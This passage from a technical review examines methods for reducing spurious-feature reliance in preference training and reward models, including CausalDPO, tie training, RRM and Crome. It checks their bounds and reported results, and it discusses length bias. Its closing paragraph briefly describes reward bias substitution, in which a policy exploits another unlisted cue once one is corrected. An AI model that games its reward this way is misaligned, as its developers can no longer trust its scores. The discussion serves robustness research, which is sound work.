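$\mathcal{R}_n$ measures how easily the class of policies can fit noise, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change. The distributions $p$ and $q$ describe how often each environment occurs in testing and training, respectively.

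Zhao and colleagues take this bound as support for their objective, but the two use different MMDs. The objective's MMD compares the policy's outputs between clusters of training data. Reducing it does not change the MMD in the bound, which compares test environments with training environments and is unaffected by training. The bound applies equally to a policy trained with plain DPO.

It is also loose when there are few environments. With five of them and 95% confidence, the middle term alone is $1.21B$, more than the largest possible gap for a loss that runs from 0 to $B$. Getting this term down to $0.1B$ would take about 740 environments. (The last step of the proof also loses a constant, the limit $C$ on the size of the functions involved, so the bound can fail when $C$ exceeds 1.)

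The bound that accompanies Zhao and colleagues' amplification argument is more relevant, because training can change one of its terms, the weight on the environmental feature. But they don't prove that the penalty lowers this weight.

### Three datasets and four shifts

The experiments used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and three public datasets: Yelp2018 (businesses), MovieLens-10M (films) and Book-Crossing (books). Zhao and colleagues kept only active users and counted only high ratings as likes. They built a different shift into each dataset and also added a mixed shift to Yelp2018.

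| Shift | Dataset | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Yelp2018 | 20% of interactions, sampled to balance popular and unpopular items |
| Temporal | MovieLens-10M | The latest 20% of each user's interactions |
| Exposure | Book-Crossing | The latest 20% of interactions, plus imputed ratings for items that users hadn't rated |
| Mixed | Yelp2018 | 80% from a popularity-shift test set, 20% from a later period |

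The exposure test is the least convincing. It is meant to measure what users would like if they had seen every item, but matrix factorisation, a standard recommendation method, supplied the missing ratings. A model can therefore score well by matching that method's predictions. *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, tested exposure shift on KuaiRec, whose test data are missing completely at random and so need no imputation.

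The eight baselines were SASRec (a conventional recommender without a language model), three methods based on SFT and four based on DPO. The hit rate is the share of tests in which the item the user liked appears among the top 10 recommendations. NDCG@10 also weights each hit by its rank, from 1 for first place down to 0.29 for tenth.

| Test | Hit rate, best rival | Hit rate, CausalDPO | NDCG@10, best rival | NDCG@10, CausalDPO |
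|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity shift, Yelp | 1.02% | 1.53% | 0.61% | 0.77% |
| Temporal shift, MovieLens | 0.55% | 0.61% | 0.30% | 0.35% |
| Exposure shift, Book-Crossing | 0.59% | 0.64% | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| Mixed shift, Yelp | 0.51% | 0.53% | 0.22% | 0.24% |
| No shift, MovieLens | 0.77% | 0.79% | 0.45% | 0.48% |
| No shift, Book-Crossing | 1.70% | 1.77% | 0.90% | 0.99% |

CausalDPO came first in every row and on the same measures for the top 20. The scores are very low, partly because the models had to rank the entire catalogue. On Yelp, the liked item reached the top 10 in about 15 tests per 1,000 instead of 10.

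The headline result is a 17.17% relative gain over the best rival, averaged over four measures on the first three tests. This matches the printed scores, but Zhao and colleagues give 24.10% in the abstract on the ICML website. The paper's text also reports an average gain of 24.06% on MovieLens, but the gain calculated from the printed scores is 15.8%.

Without a shift, a model that has stopped using an unstable cue should do worse, because the cue still works there. The IRM models of Grunenwald and colleagues did do worse. CausalDPO did better without a shift, by 8.3% on average, compared with 14.6% under shift on the same two datasets, so more than half of its relative advantage on them is unrelated to the shift. Zhao and colleagues present this as a strength, since the method remains useful when its assumptions fail. It also suggests that the penalty, or something else in the training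 recipe, improves the model more generally than by removing spurious features. Yelp, where a trade-off between popular and unpopular items would be easiest to see, has no unshifted result.

In the mixed test, CausalDPO's hit rate rose from 0.53% for the top 10 to 1.51% for the top 20. Oddly, this means it placed almost twice as many liked items in places 11 to 20 as in places 1 to 10, a pattern no rival shows. Also, 80% of the test cases came from a popularity-shift test set. If they resembled the cases in the first row of the table, its top-10 hit rate should have been at least 1.2%, so either the models or the test cases must have been quite different from those behind that row.

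### How large is the noise?

Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars, so one has to estimate the noise from other results in the paper.

Two of the baselines, DMPO and SDPO, extend DPO to several rejected items per preferred item. In the main experiments, all the DPO-based methods used just one rejected item, which should reduce DMPO and SDPO to ordinary DPO. Yet DMPO and SDPO had NDCG@10 scores of 0.26% and 0.54% on Yelp, and 0.10% and 0.25% on Book-Crossing. Different settings may explain the gap between them, but it is larger than CausalDPO's lead over the best baseline on either dataset.

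CausalDPO's own scores also vary. On MovieLens, its hit rate drops from 0.61% in the main results to 0.58% in the ablations, and its NDCG@10 drops from 0.35% to 0.32%. Its lead over the best rival was 0.06 percentage points on hit rate and 0.05 on NDCG@10.

The number of test cases is also unknown. Using all the held-out Yelp interactions would give up to 312,000, enough to make sampling error negligible. But there may have been only 392. CausalDPO's hit rates on Yelp, 1.53% for the top 10 and 1.79% for the top 20, match 6 and 7 hits out of 392, and the rates for two rivals, BIGRec and RW, match between 2 and 5 hits. Most of the other methods' rates don't fit 392, so it is only a guess. If it is right, CausalDPO led the best rival in the top 10 by about two hits.

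Two Qwen models of similar size to Llama gave results close to Llama's when trained with CausalDPO, with 0.76% and 0.80% on Yelp and 0.35% and 0.38% on MovieLens. This makes it less likely that the main result came from one lucky run. The evidence would be stronger if Zhao and colleagues had also trained the Qwen models without the penalty.

### Recovering what DPO lost

The ablations remove SFT, the preference stage, or both. The table also includes plain DPO scores, which Zhao and colleagues report separately for two of the datasets. Each cell gives the top-10 hit rate, then NDCG@10.

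| Training | Yelp | MovieLens | Book-Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32% / 0.37% | 0.46% / 0.22% | 0.27% / 0.12% |
| SFT only | 1.47% / 0.69% | 0.55% / 0.28% | 0.52% / 0.30% |
| Plain DPO | not reported | 0.43% / 0.20% | 0.19% / 0.10% |
| CausalDPO without SFT | 1.28% / 0.54% | 0.52% / 0.26% | 0.25% / 0.12% |
| SFT, then CausalDPO | 1.53% / 0.77% | 0.58% / 0.32% | 0.64% / 0.37% |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT alone, and even worse than the model with no fine-tuning, on both datasets where Zhao and colleagues report its results. Their claim that CausalDPO improves on DPO by 205.9% on Book-Crossing therefore uses a weak baseline. The hit rate rose from 0.19% with DPO to 0.64% with CausalDPO, but SFT alone reached 0.52%. About three quarters of the improvement on Book-Crossing, and four fifths on MovieLens, only recovers what DPO lost relative to SFT.

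Compared with SFT alone, CausalDPO improved the hit rate by 4% on Yelp, 5% on MovieLens and 23% on Book-Crossing. It improved NDCG@10 by 12%, 14% and 23%, respectively.

SFT also accounts for most of the lead on Yelp. With SFT alone, the model had a hit rate of 1.47% and an NDCG@10 of 0.69%. The best rival scores in the main comparison were 1.02% and 0.61%, even though some of the rivals are also SFT methods. The model with no fine-tuning also had a higher hit rate than any rival. Either the rivals were run under worse conditions or the two sets of results used different tests. Either way, the 50% lead in hit rate on Yelp is little evidence of the penalty's effect.

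Zhao and colleagues also added the penalty to three variants of DPO: SimPO, which drops the reference policy; CPO, which balances several objectives; and Dr.DPO, which protects against noisy labels. The penalty improved 23 of 24 scores, such as CPO's hit rate on Book-Crossing, which rose from 0.34% to 0.47%. The exception is probably a misprint, because SimPO's reported hit rate is 0.45% and its NDCG@10 is 0.03%. With one liked item per test, that hit rate would give an NDCG@10 of 0.13% even if every hit came in tenth place.

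This is the best evidence that the penalty helps. But only one of the six combinations of variant and dataset, Dr.DPO on MovieLens, beat SFT alone on both the hit rate and NDCG@10. In most cases the penalty reduced the harm from preference training, but not enough to make that training worthwhile.

The penalty lengthens training moderately. An epoch on Book-Crossing took 2,482 seconds with DPO and 2,971 with CausalDPO, an increase of about 20%. Adding the penalty to SimPO, the fastest variant, raised the time from 1,445 to 2,280 seconds.

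### Why plain DPO did so badly

The strongest rival on Yelp came with a simpler explanation of the damage. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, consider preferred items that follow a distribution $p(y \mid x)$ and rejected items that follow $q(y \mid x)$. They prove that the best policy under the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

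If the rejected items are chosen uniformly at random, $q$ is the same for every item, and DPO multiplies the reference policy by popularity to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose one film is four times as popular as another, and the SFT model recommends them in that proportion. After DPO, the ratio is 8 to 1 at $\beta = 2$, 64 to 1 at $\beta = 0.5$, and over 4 million to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. The ratio is always finite, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' amplification argument, where it grows without limit.

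Gao and colleagues also tested this by dividing 100 items into five groups by popularity and training a model to recommend them without any user history. The SFT model slightly favoured the most popular group, while the DPO model recommended items almost exclusively from that group.

Popular items appear more often among the preferred items than among the random rejected ones, so DPO learns to favor popular items. This explains the result without a hidden environment. The formula also suggests a remedy that needs no clusters. If the developer samples rejected items in proportion to their overall popularity, the ratio $p/q$ measures how much more these users like an item than people in general do. Gao and colleagues' remedy, SPRec, alternates SFT with DPO and uses the model's earlier recommendations as rejected items, so the model learns to recommend overrecommended items less often.

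The formula makes $\beta$ an important setting. CausalDPO did best on Book-Crossing at $\beta = 2$, where the distortion is fairly mild. Zhao and colleagues leave the detailed settings to their code repository and don't report in the paper which $\beta$ plain DPO used. A much smaller value could explain most of plain DPO's poor score. They also found that CausalDPO worked best after four rounds of the iterative training that Gao and colleagues introduced, whereas SPRec had only one round in the comparison. Their discussion of settings covers the number of rounds, the number of rejected items and $\beta$, but not the penalty weight $\lambda$.

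### Do the clusters matter?

Zhao and colleagues plotted the model's representations and coloured each point by its cluster. On Yelp the clusters tended to follow popularity, shifting gradually from popular to unpopular items. On MovieLens they followed stages in time. CausalDPO's accuracy also fell less than that of the compared methods from the most popular fifth of items to the least popular, and from the earliest test period to the latest. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method finds meaningful environments, but they give no measure of how closely the clusters match popularity or time.

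If the Yelp clusters do follow popularity, CausalDPO's penalty may help by correcting popularity bias rather than by removing a confounder. The model gives high probabilities to popular items, which users with mainstream tastes mostly like, and low probabilities to the items that users with unusual tastes like. Equalising the scores between these clusters pushes the model to raise its probabilities for little-known items that users liked, or to lower them for popular ones. Either change should help on test data that balance popular and unpopular items.

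Zhao and colleagues argue that even if the clusters don't match the real environments, the penalty still reduces differences between clusters, which smooths the policy's outputs and weakens environment-specific noise. That may well be true, but this smoothing doesn't require the clusters to correspond to anything real.

The penalty compares finite samples, and two small samples from the same distribution nearly always differ. If two clusters each have four prompts, and every output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true MMD is zero. With the Gaussian kernel used earlier, however, the estimated squared MMD averages 0.10, about the true value when the clusters' probabilities of an output of 1 differ by 35 percentage points. The policy can reduce this part of the penalty only by making its outputs more alike across all prompts. A penalty computed on random clusters would therefore also discourage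 extreme outputs, which might help a model that DPO has pushed towards a few popular items.

A control with random clusters of the same sizes would distinguish between the two explanations. If random clusters worked as well as DBSCAN's, the gain would come from smoothing, and a larger $\beta$ or a shorter preference stage might achieve the same. If they did clearly worse, DBSCAN's clusters would have to contain useful information. Zhao and colleagues report no such control. Wu and colleagues ran a similar one for their graph method, and accuracy on shifted data fell when they replaced the environment estimator with a plain average over the $K$ branches. They also repeated every experiment five times and reported the variation.

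Another useful comparison would be between the clusters and recorded environments. Zhao and colleagues argue that even explicit environment labels may not be enough to guide a model towards stable relationships. They cite Wu and colleagues, who found this for graph networks, but it may not hold for recommendations. MovieLens records when each user rated each film, and anyone can count how popular a business is on Yelp. If the clusters mostly correspond to time and popularity, grouping the training data directly by those two variables would be simpler and would keep the groups the same from one batch to the next.

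## Teaching invariance with constructed response pairs

A developer who suspects that a particular cue is spurious can show the model pairs of responses that differ in that cue and are otherwise equally good. The developer then doesn't have to find environments in which the cue varies.

An older approach rebalances existing comparisons, which takes less work than constructing new ones. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) selected training pairs so that length differences between preferred and rejected responses were symmetric around zero. On one dataset, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length. Balancing can also overcorrect. In the running example, a mean length difference of zero gave length a weight of −0.40, because better answers still tended to be longer. Constructed pairs avoid this problem if quality is equal within each pair.

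### Ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues call their method tie training. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. The developer tosses a coin to decide which response to label as preferred, then adds the pair to the ordinary comparisons. The DPO loss stays the same.

A random label sounds useless, but it penalises any confident opinion about the pair. If the model's margin in favour of one response is $m$, the expected loss is

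$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is smallest at $m = 0$. Suppose the model favours the longer response by a margin of 1. If the coin agrees, the pair pulls the length weight up with strength 0.27. If the coin disagrees, it pulls the weight down with strength 0.73. The average pull is therefore downwards, and it disappears when the model becomes indifferent. By contrast, adding pairs in which the shorter answer always wins could push the weight below zero.

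Quality doesn't differ within a tie, so the tie has no direct effect on the quality weight. If ordinary pairs make up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the balance condition for the weights becomes

$$\big(\alpha\,\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\big)\,\theta = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{tie}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared length difference in the ties. The matrix on the left determines the curvature of the loss, i.e. how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. Ties add curvature only in the direction of length. They add nothing to $\mu$ because the random labels cancel.

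When the spurious features are uncorrelated and equally variable, both in the ordinary pairs and in the ties, the spurious weights shrink at least to a fraction

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their former size, where $\lambda_0$ is the mean squared spurious difference in ordinary pairs. With half ties, $\lambda_0 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 3$, this fraction is 0.25. In the running example, the length weight actually falls to 0.20 of its former size, from 0.32 to 0.06.

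| Share of ties | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Loss on ordinary pairs | Loss after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.639 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.639 | 0.672 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.642 | 0.658 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.645 | 0.653 |
| Model that sees only quality | 0.60 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.648 |

The weight on quality rises because the weight on length had captured part of quality's effect. Moya and colleagues found the same effect in a log-linear simulation, where adding ties closed about four fifths of the gap between the core weights and those of a model trained on core features alone.

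The size of the length differences in the ties matters as much as the number of ties. If the differences were twice as large, $\sigma^2$ would be 12, and 10% ties would reduce the length weight about as much as 30% do in the table.

Tie training can override annotators' preference for length because the ties are labeled by coin flip. It can also help when annotators are unbiased but the model measures quality imperfectly. *Selective Tie Learning*, the follow-up by Moya and colleagues, simulates this case with annotators who judge by quality alone and a model that receives only noisy indicators of it. Adding 500 ties to 1,000 ordinary pairs raised accuracy from 71.0% to 81.1% on test data where the spurious features were uninformative. Accuracy on data like the training data fell from 86.0% to 84.2% because the model relied less on the spurious features, which were useful evidence there.

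### Tests on a neural network and on hotels

The formula assumes fixed features with adjustable weights, whereas a neural network learns its own features. To test tie training on a neural network, Moya and colleagues generated core and spurious features, mixed them using a fixed random network, and trained a second network to rank the results. In each tie, the core features were identical and the spurious features had opposite signs.

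Without ties, accuracy on data with reversed spurious correlations stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% with enough training pairs. The ties helped little in small training sets, where estimation error dominated.

The network still relied on the spurious features. Its accuracy was about 45 points higher when they agreed with quality than when they opposed it, compared with 70 points without ties. This is hard to reconcile with 70% accuracy under reversal, because a 45-point gap limits accuracy on opposed pairs to at most 55%. Either many of the reversed test pairs still had features that agreed with quality, or the two measurements came from rather different models.

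For the language-model test, Moya and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the hotel task, using 5,000 ordinary pairs plus enough ties to make up 30% of the training set. The two hotels in a tie had nearly equal utility. In "informative" ties, one hotel chosen at random had the most attractive spurious attributes and the other had the least attractive. In "non-informative" ties, the spurious attributes followed utility as usual, so they hardly differed between the two hotels.

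| Training | As in training | Correlation suppressed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy under reversal by 22.5 points without lowering accuracy on familiar data. Both kinds of tie added the same number of pairs, so the ten-point difference between them isn't due to extra training data. In a separate test that varied the share of ties, the first 10% produced 11.4 points of the total 22.3-point gain. The running example shows the same diminishing returns.

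Oddly, the model with informative ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was suppressed. A leftover preference for attractive lobbies would produce the opposite order, and an overcorrection would have made familiar data the hardest of the three test sets. The suppressed test set may have been harder for other reasons. In any case, the ties varied exactly the attributes that the test reversed, so the experiment shows that the model can learn to ignore a cue its developer has identified.

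### Choosing which ties to train on

A tie on which the model is already indifferent teaches it nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore asks which ties to pick from a large pool. Moya and colleagues first train a model on ordinary pairs, then score each tie by its influence, the predicted reduction in reliance on spurious features from adding that tie:

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{m_j}{2}\big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle.$$

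Here $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, $m_j$ is the model's margin on the tie, and $d_j$ is the difference in spurious features. $E$ is the mean squared contribution of the spurious features to the margin, and $\nabla_s E$ is its gradient with respect to the spurious weights. $K_s$ is the curvature of the loss in those weights after the core weights have readjusted. The tanh factor measures how strongly the tie pushes on the weights, and the last factor measures whether that push reduces overall reliance on spurious features. Some ties increase this reliance, because lowering one spurious weight can raise another.

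Computing influence for a language model takes a lot of compute. Margin selection takes less, because it ranks ties by the size of $m_j$ and needs only the model's probabilities for the two responses. If the spurious differences follow a suitable Gaussian distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m_j \tanh(m_j/2)$. The expected benefit is then about 76 times as large for a tie with a margin of 2 as for one with a margin of 0.2.

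Moya and colleagues tested both rules with the small Llama model on two tasks, each with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One was a new version of the hotel task. The other used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, where the safe answer always won and usually contained more blue-diamond emojis. Deleting the emojis from a safe answer produced a tie. In the table, "uninformative" means the cue was unrelated to the correct choice.

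| Ties added | Hotels, cue reversed | Hotels, cue uninformative | Emojis, cue reversed | Emojis, cue uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

The tests with an uninformative cue matter because a model that had learned to dislike emojis would also do well when the cue was reversed. Margin selection did about as well as influence selection on the hotel task and better on the emoji task. With a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, margin selection again beat random selection on both tasks at 500 ties, though in a single run.

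Training on the full pool still gave the best results. Selecting a subset saves training time but not the work of making the ties. For emojis, training on the full pool also lowered accuracy on familiar data from 96.1% to 92.6%.

These results came from training a new model on the ordinary pairs and ties together. Adding ties after a model had finished training was less reliable. On hotels with the full pool, a model trained this way reached 80.2% accuracy under reversal, but its mean squared margin on held-out ties rose from 27.4 to 32.8, compared with 0.5 for the newly trained model. Its accuracy improved even though it had become more sensitive to the spurious attributes. Tests of such methods should therefore measure margins on ties as well as accuracy.

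### Answers to somebody else's question

Most answers are harder to edit than hotels or emojis. *RRM* (2024) avoids editing by reusing answers under prompts they weren't written for. It aims to separate signals that depend on the prompt from "context-free artifacts" such as length or formatting. Some added pairs label an answer to the prompt as better than a random answer to a different prompt. Others contain two answers to other prompts and are labelled as ties, since a long essay on tax law answers a request for a pancake recipe no better than a short one.

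This requires no editing and no list of spurious features. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which proposes another kind of added data, reports that the approach works.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine such ties with edited answers in a method called Crome. It builds the training data as follows:

1. A large language model lists the core attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or clarity.
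2. The model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute, and the better version becomes the preferred response.
3. The method places pairs of answers, both edited and original, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. It keeps only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

The third step partly corrects a side effect of the second. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the edited pairs could teach the reward model to score longer answers higher. Under an unrelated question, the same two answers still differ in length, but neither should be preferred.

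Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. "Joint" models read both answers together, while "separate" models score each answer on its own.

| Reward model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, joint | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 9B, separate | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
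| Qwen 7B, joint | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 7B, separate | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2B, joint | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma 2B, separate | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

RRM beat ordinary training in all six comparisons, and Crome beat RRM in all six. Crome's lead came mainly from safety (6 to 12 points) and reasoning (1 to 10 points). On ordinary chat, it was slightly behind RRM in five of the six. When the reward models picked the best of 32 answers, a language-model judge preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with ties in the rest.

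RewardBench measures general accuracy, so a model can improve its score without learning to ignore spurious features. Crome's edited pairs also contain a strong model's judgments about quality, which would improve a reward model even if it didn't rely on spurious features. reWordBench is a better test because it changes the wording or format of RewardBench items without changing their meaning. In a run where a weaker, open model edited Crome's pairs, the ordinary reward model scored 60.0% on reWordBench, RRM 64.7% and Crome 67.9%. Crome led RRM by 3.2 points on reWordBench and 2.6 points on RewardBench, so most of its lead seems to reflect better general judgment. RRM's lead over ordinary training grew from 1.9 points on RewardBench to 4.7 on reWordBench, which is clearer evidence of robustness.

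The ablations support the ties as well. Every version of Crome with some kind of tie did better than the version with only edited pairs. (The printed loss gives the tie term the wrong sign, so minimising it would drive tied scores apart. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite.)

However, a flexible reward model could fit the ties under unrelated questions by giving any two irrelevant answers the same score, while still rewarding length among relevant ones. The results on reWordBench suggest that the invariance carries over to relevant answers at least partly, but no theorem guarantees this. Moya and colleagues also point out that their theory doesn't cover such ties, because two answers to different questions generally differ in core features as well.

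*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) targets length specifically. According to Moya and colleagues, it uses counterfactual augmentation to construct tie-like comparisons and, like RRM, keeps many added pairs even after filtering.

### Can anyone change one feature and nothing else?

The argument for ties assumes that both responses are equally good. This is very nearly true when the only difference is that decorative emojis have been deleted from a safety answer. It is more doubtful for the hotel attributes. Real guests may well care when a hotel was last renovated, and the renovation year is spurious in the experiment only because the utility formula omits it.

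Length is harder still, because cutting an answer by half usually removes something useful. Suppose half of the training pairs are ties with $\sigma^2 = 3$, as before, but each unit of added length also adds half a unit of quality. The random labels now teach the model that the longer, better answer is worth no more than the shorter, worse one. The weight on quality stays at 0.44 instead of rising to 0.57, and the weight on length drops to −0.085, which replaces the bias towards length with a small bias against it.

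Moya and colleagues reply that ties don't need to be exact, as long as core differences are small compared with spurious ones. They support this with a simulation in which near-ties worked almost as well as exact ties. However, the core differences in that simulation were independent of the spurious ones, and errors of that kind do little harm. In the running example, random quality differences with a variance of 0.1 would give weights of 0.51 on quality and 0.07 on length. Systematic errors are dangerous, for example when shortening an answer nearly always makes it worse, but the simulation doesn't test them.

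If annotators share the bias, a better judge, such as an expert with more time or an automatic check of correctness, has to decide which pairs are equally good. Annotators who give quality a weight of 0.44 and length a weight of 0.32 will call two answers equal when the longer one is worse by 0.73 units of quality for each extra unit of length. A model that has learned these annotators' taste already gives such a pair a margin of zero, so adding any number of these ties would not change its weights.

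Srivastava and colleagues tried paraphrasing answers to produce ties, but note that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content and may not vary style the way real answers do. They also tried rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style, which did best on reWordBench, although the match was imperfect. They prefer to use unrelated questions because that method leaves the answers unchanged.

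Their edited pairs still need a model that can change one core attribute at a time. They prove that the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features, so even many unknown cues would add little error. But the proof assumes perfect edits and spurious features that don't respond to changes in core ones. The second assumption excludes cases where making an answer clearer also makes it longer, which the paper gives as a reason for adding ties.

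Imperfect pairs also matter for methods that edit a trained model. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of matched pairs, each with a good answer and one that exploits a weakness of reward models, to find directions in a reward model's internal representation. It then removes those directions from the vector that converts the representation into a score, without retraining. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness and preserved general ability. In the running example, removing a pure length direction would leave weights of 0.44 on quality and 0 on length. If the pairs also differed by half a unit of quality per unit of length, removing the resulting direction would leave 0.22 on quality and −0.11 on length.

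### What the developer has to know

Moya and colleagues write that tie training doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious features. This is true of the loss, which has no term for them, but a tie can only affect how the model treats features that differ between its two responses. They suggest three ways to construct ties: edit a known feature, vary several plausible ones, or pair answers across prompts when nothing is known. The third is the RRM construction, which their later paper says the theory doesn't cover. That paper also says that how to construct useful ties for unknown features is an open question.

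The table compares these requirements with those of the earlier methods.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimization | The source of each comparison | The cue's link to the label varies between sources, and the core link doesn't |
| Inferred environments | A reference model or extra variables | The reference model relies on the cue, or the variables separate it from quality |
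| MMD penalty | The value of the cue in each response | The cue is unrelated to quality, or the label accounts for the relationship |
| Tie training | Pairs that differ in the cue | The responses in each pair are equally good |
| RRM | Answers to many different prompts | Indifference learned on irrelevant answers carries over to relevant ones |
| Crome | A model that can name and edit core attributes | The edits change quality in the intended direction, and the ties carry over as in RRM |

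Ties have a clear advantage when every source shares the same bias, which invariant risk minimization can't detect. Ties still reduce the weight on length in that case, because they rely on the developer's knowledge that the two answers are equally good. Penalising reward differences between length bins, as Wang and colleagues do, also works with a single source, but it penalises even the differences that arise because long answers are better on average. Well-made ties avoid this problem because they compare answers of equal quality.

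Unlike ties, recorded environments can reveal which cue to worry about. A developer who knows which comparisons came from annotator groups A and B could identify length as the unstable cue, then construct ties that vary it. The ties could remove the preference for length that both groups share, which comparing the groups would never expose.

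## Features that are partly informative or left off the list

Someone who asks for a step-by-step guide may have good reason to prefer the longer of two answers, but treating length as spurious assumes that it should never decide between them. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that earlier corrections for length bias made reward models less accurate because they neglected this legitimate influence. They propose an adaptive correction and report that it reduces unnecessary verbosity while improving the responses overall.

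### Length that depends on the prompt

Suppose half of the prompts ask for detail and the other half are quick questions. The longer answer rightly wins 80% of comparisons on requests for detail and 40% on quick questions. The table leaves out all other features and codes length differences as +1 or −1, as before.

| Treatment of length | Weight, requests for detail | Weight, quick questions | Accuracy | Loss |
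|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight on every prompt | 0.41 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.673 |
| Length removed | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| Weight depends on the prompt | 1.39 | −0.41 | 70% | 0.587 |

Removing length does more harm here than leaving the crude bias toward length in place. The core feature is "length when the user wants detail", so a developer who lists "length" as spurious has defined the spurious feature too broadly.

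Comparing sources can lead to the same mistake. If requests for detail make up 90% of one source and 10% of another, the longer answer wins 76% of comparisons in the first and 44% in the second. The effect of length then looks unstable, even though the two groups of annotators would have the same preferences on any given prompt. A model whose length weight depends on the prompt would pass the invariance test, but a developer who had already removed length could not find that model.

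*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for assuming that reward rises linearly with length. A curve may describe the bias better, but one that depends only on length still applies the same correction to both kinds of prompt.

*One Bias After Another* avoids the problem by requiring a reward model to ignore length only when correctness is the same. Every reward model in its tests failed this standard by a statistically significant margin. The older model that rewarded verbosity did no better than chance when answers had their normal length, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was verbose.

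### Adapting an unstable feature

A feature's value sometimes depends on the audience, which the prompt may not reveal. Discarding the feature then protects against the worst case but wastes information. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh et al., 2023) examines when a model can use such a feature safely.

In the coloured-digit task, shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in every environment, while the reliability of colour varies. If colour is right 90% of the time in a new environment, a model given this figure can reach 90% accuracy by following colour. If colour is right only 10% of the time, the model can do equally well by predicting the opposite label to the one colour indicates. At 60%, colour can't improve accuracy, because shape is the better guide whenever the two disagree, but it can still improve the predicted probabilities.

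To benefit, the model has to learn how the unstable feature behaves in the new environment. Fresh labels are the most direct source. Eastwood and colleagues propose a method for when there are none, called Stable Feature Boosting:

1. Train one predictor on the stable features and another on the unstable ones.
2. In the new environment, treat the stable predictor's guesses as provisional labels.
3. Refit the unstable predictor to those labels, correct for the errors in them, and combine the two predictors.

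Annotator group C shows how the correction can work. The better answer wins 80% of its comparisons, and the longer answer wins 30%. Suppose the developer has the pairs but not the group's choices. If quality and length are independent among winners, the better answer is also the longer one in 38% of pairs (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7). The developer can count these pairs and solve $0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.38$ for the longer answer's win rate, which gives $p = 0.3$.

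Eastwood and colleagues prove that the stable predictor's guesses need to be only slightly better than chance, given enough unlabelled data. But the stable and unstable features have to be independent once the label and environment are known.

This condition is doubtful for quality and length. In group A, the better answer is the longer one in 74% of pairs, and the same calculation correctly gives $p = 0.9$. If another group judged the same pairs by quality alone, the longer answer would win only about 64% of the time. The unlabelled pairs would be unchanged, so the method would still give 90% and assign length a weight of 2.20, when the right weight is zero.

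Adaptation is also meant to predict what the new group will choose. That makes sense when the developer wants to serve the group's taste, such as one country's preference for formal language. But if the developer regards group A's taste for long answers as a bias, adapting to it brings the bias back.

### How optimisation changes the test

The binning penalty and CausalRM can both miss a feature that nobody listed. Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting a listed feature can make an unlisted one a bigger problem. Spurious features often correlate with quality and with one another, so when one stops earning reward, a policy may exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution".

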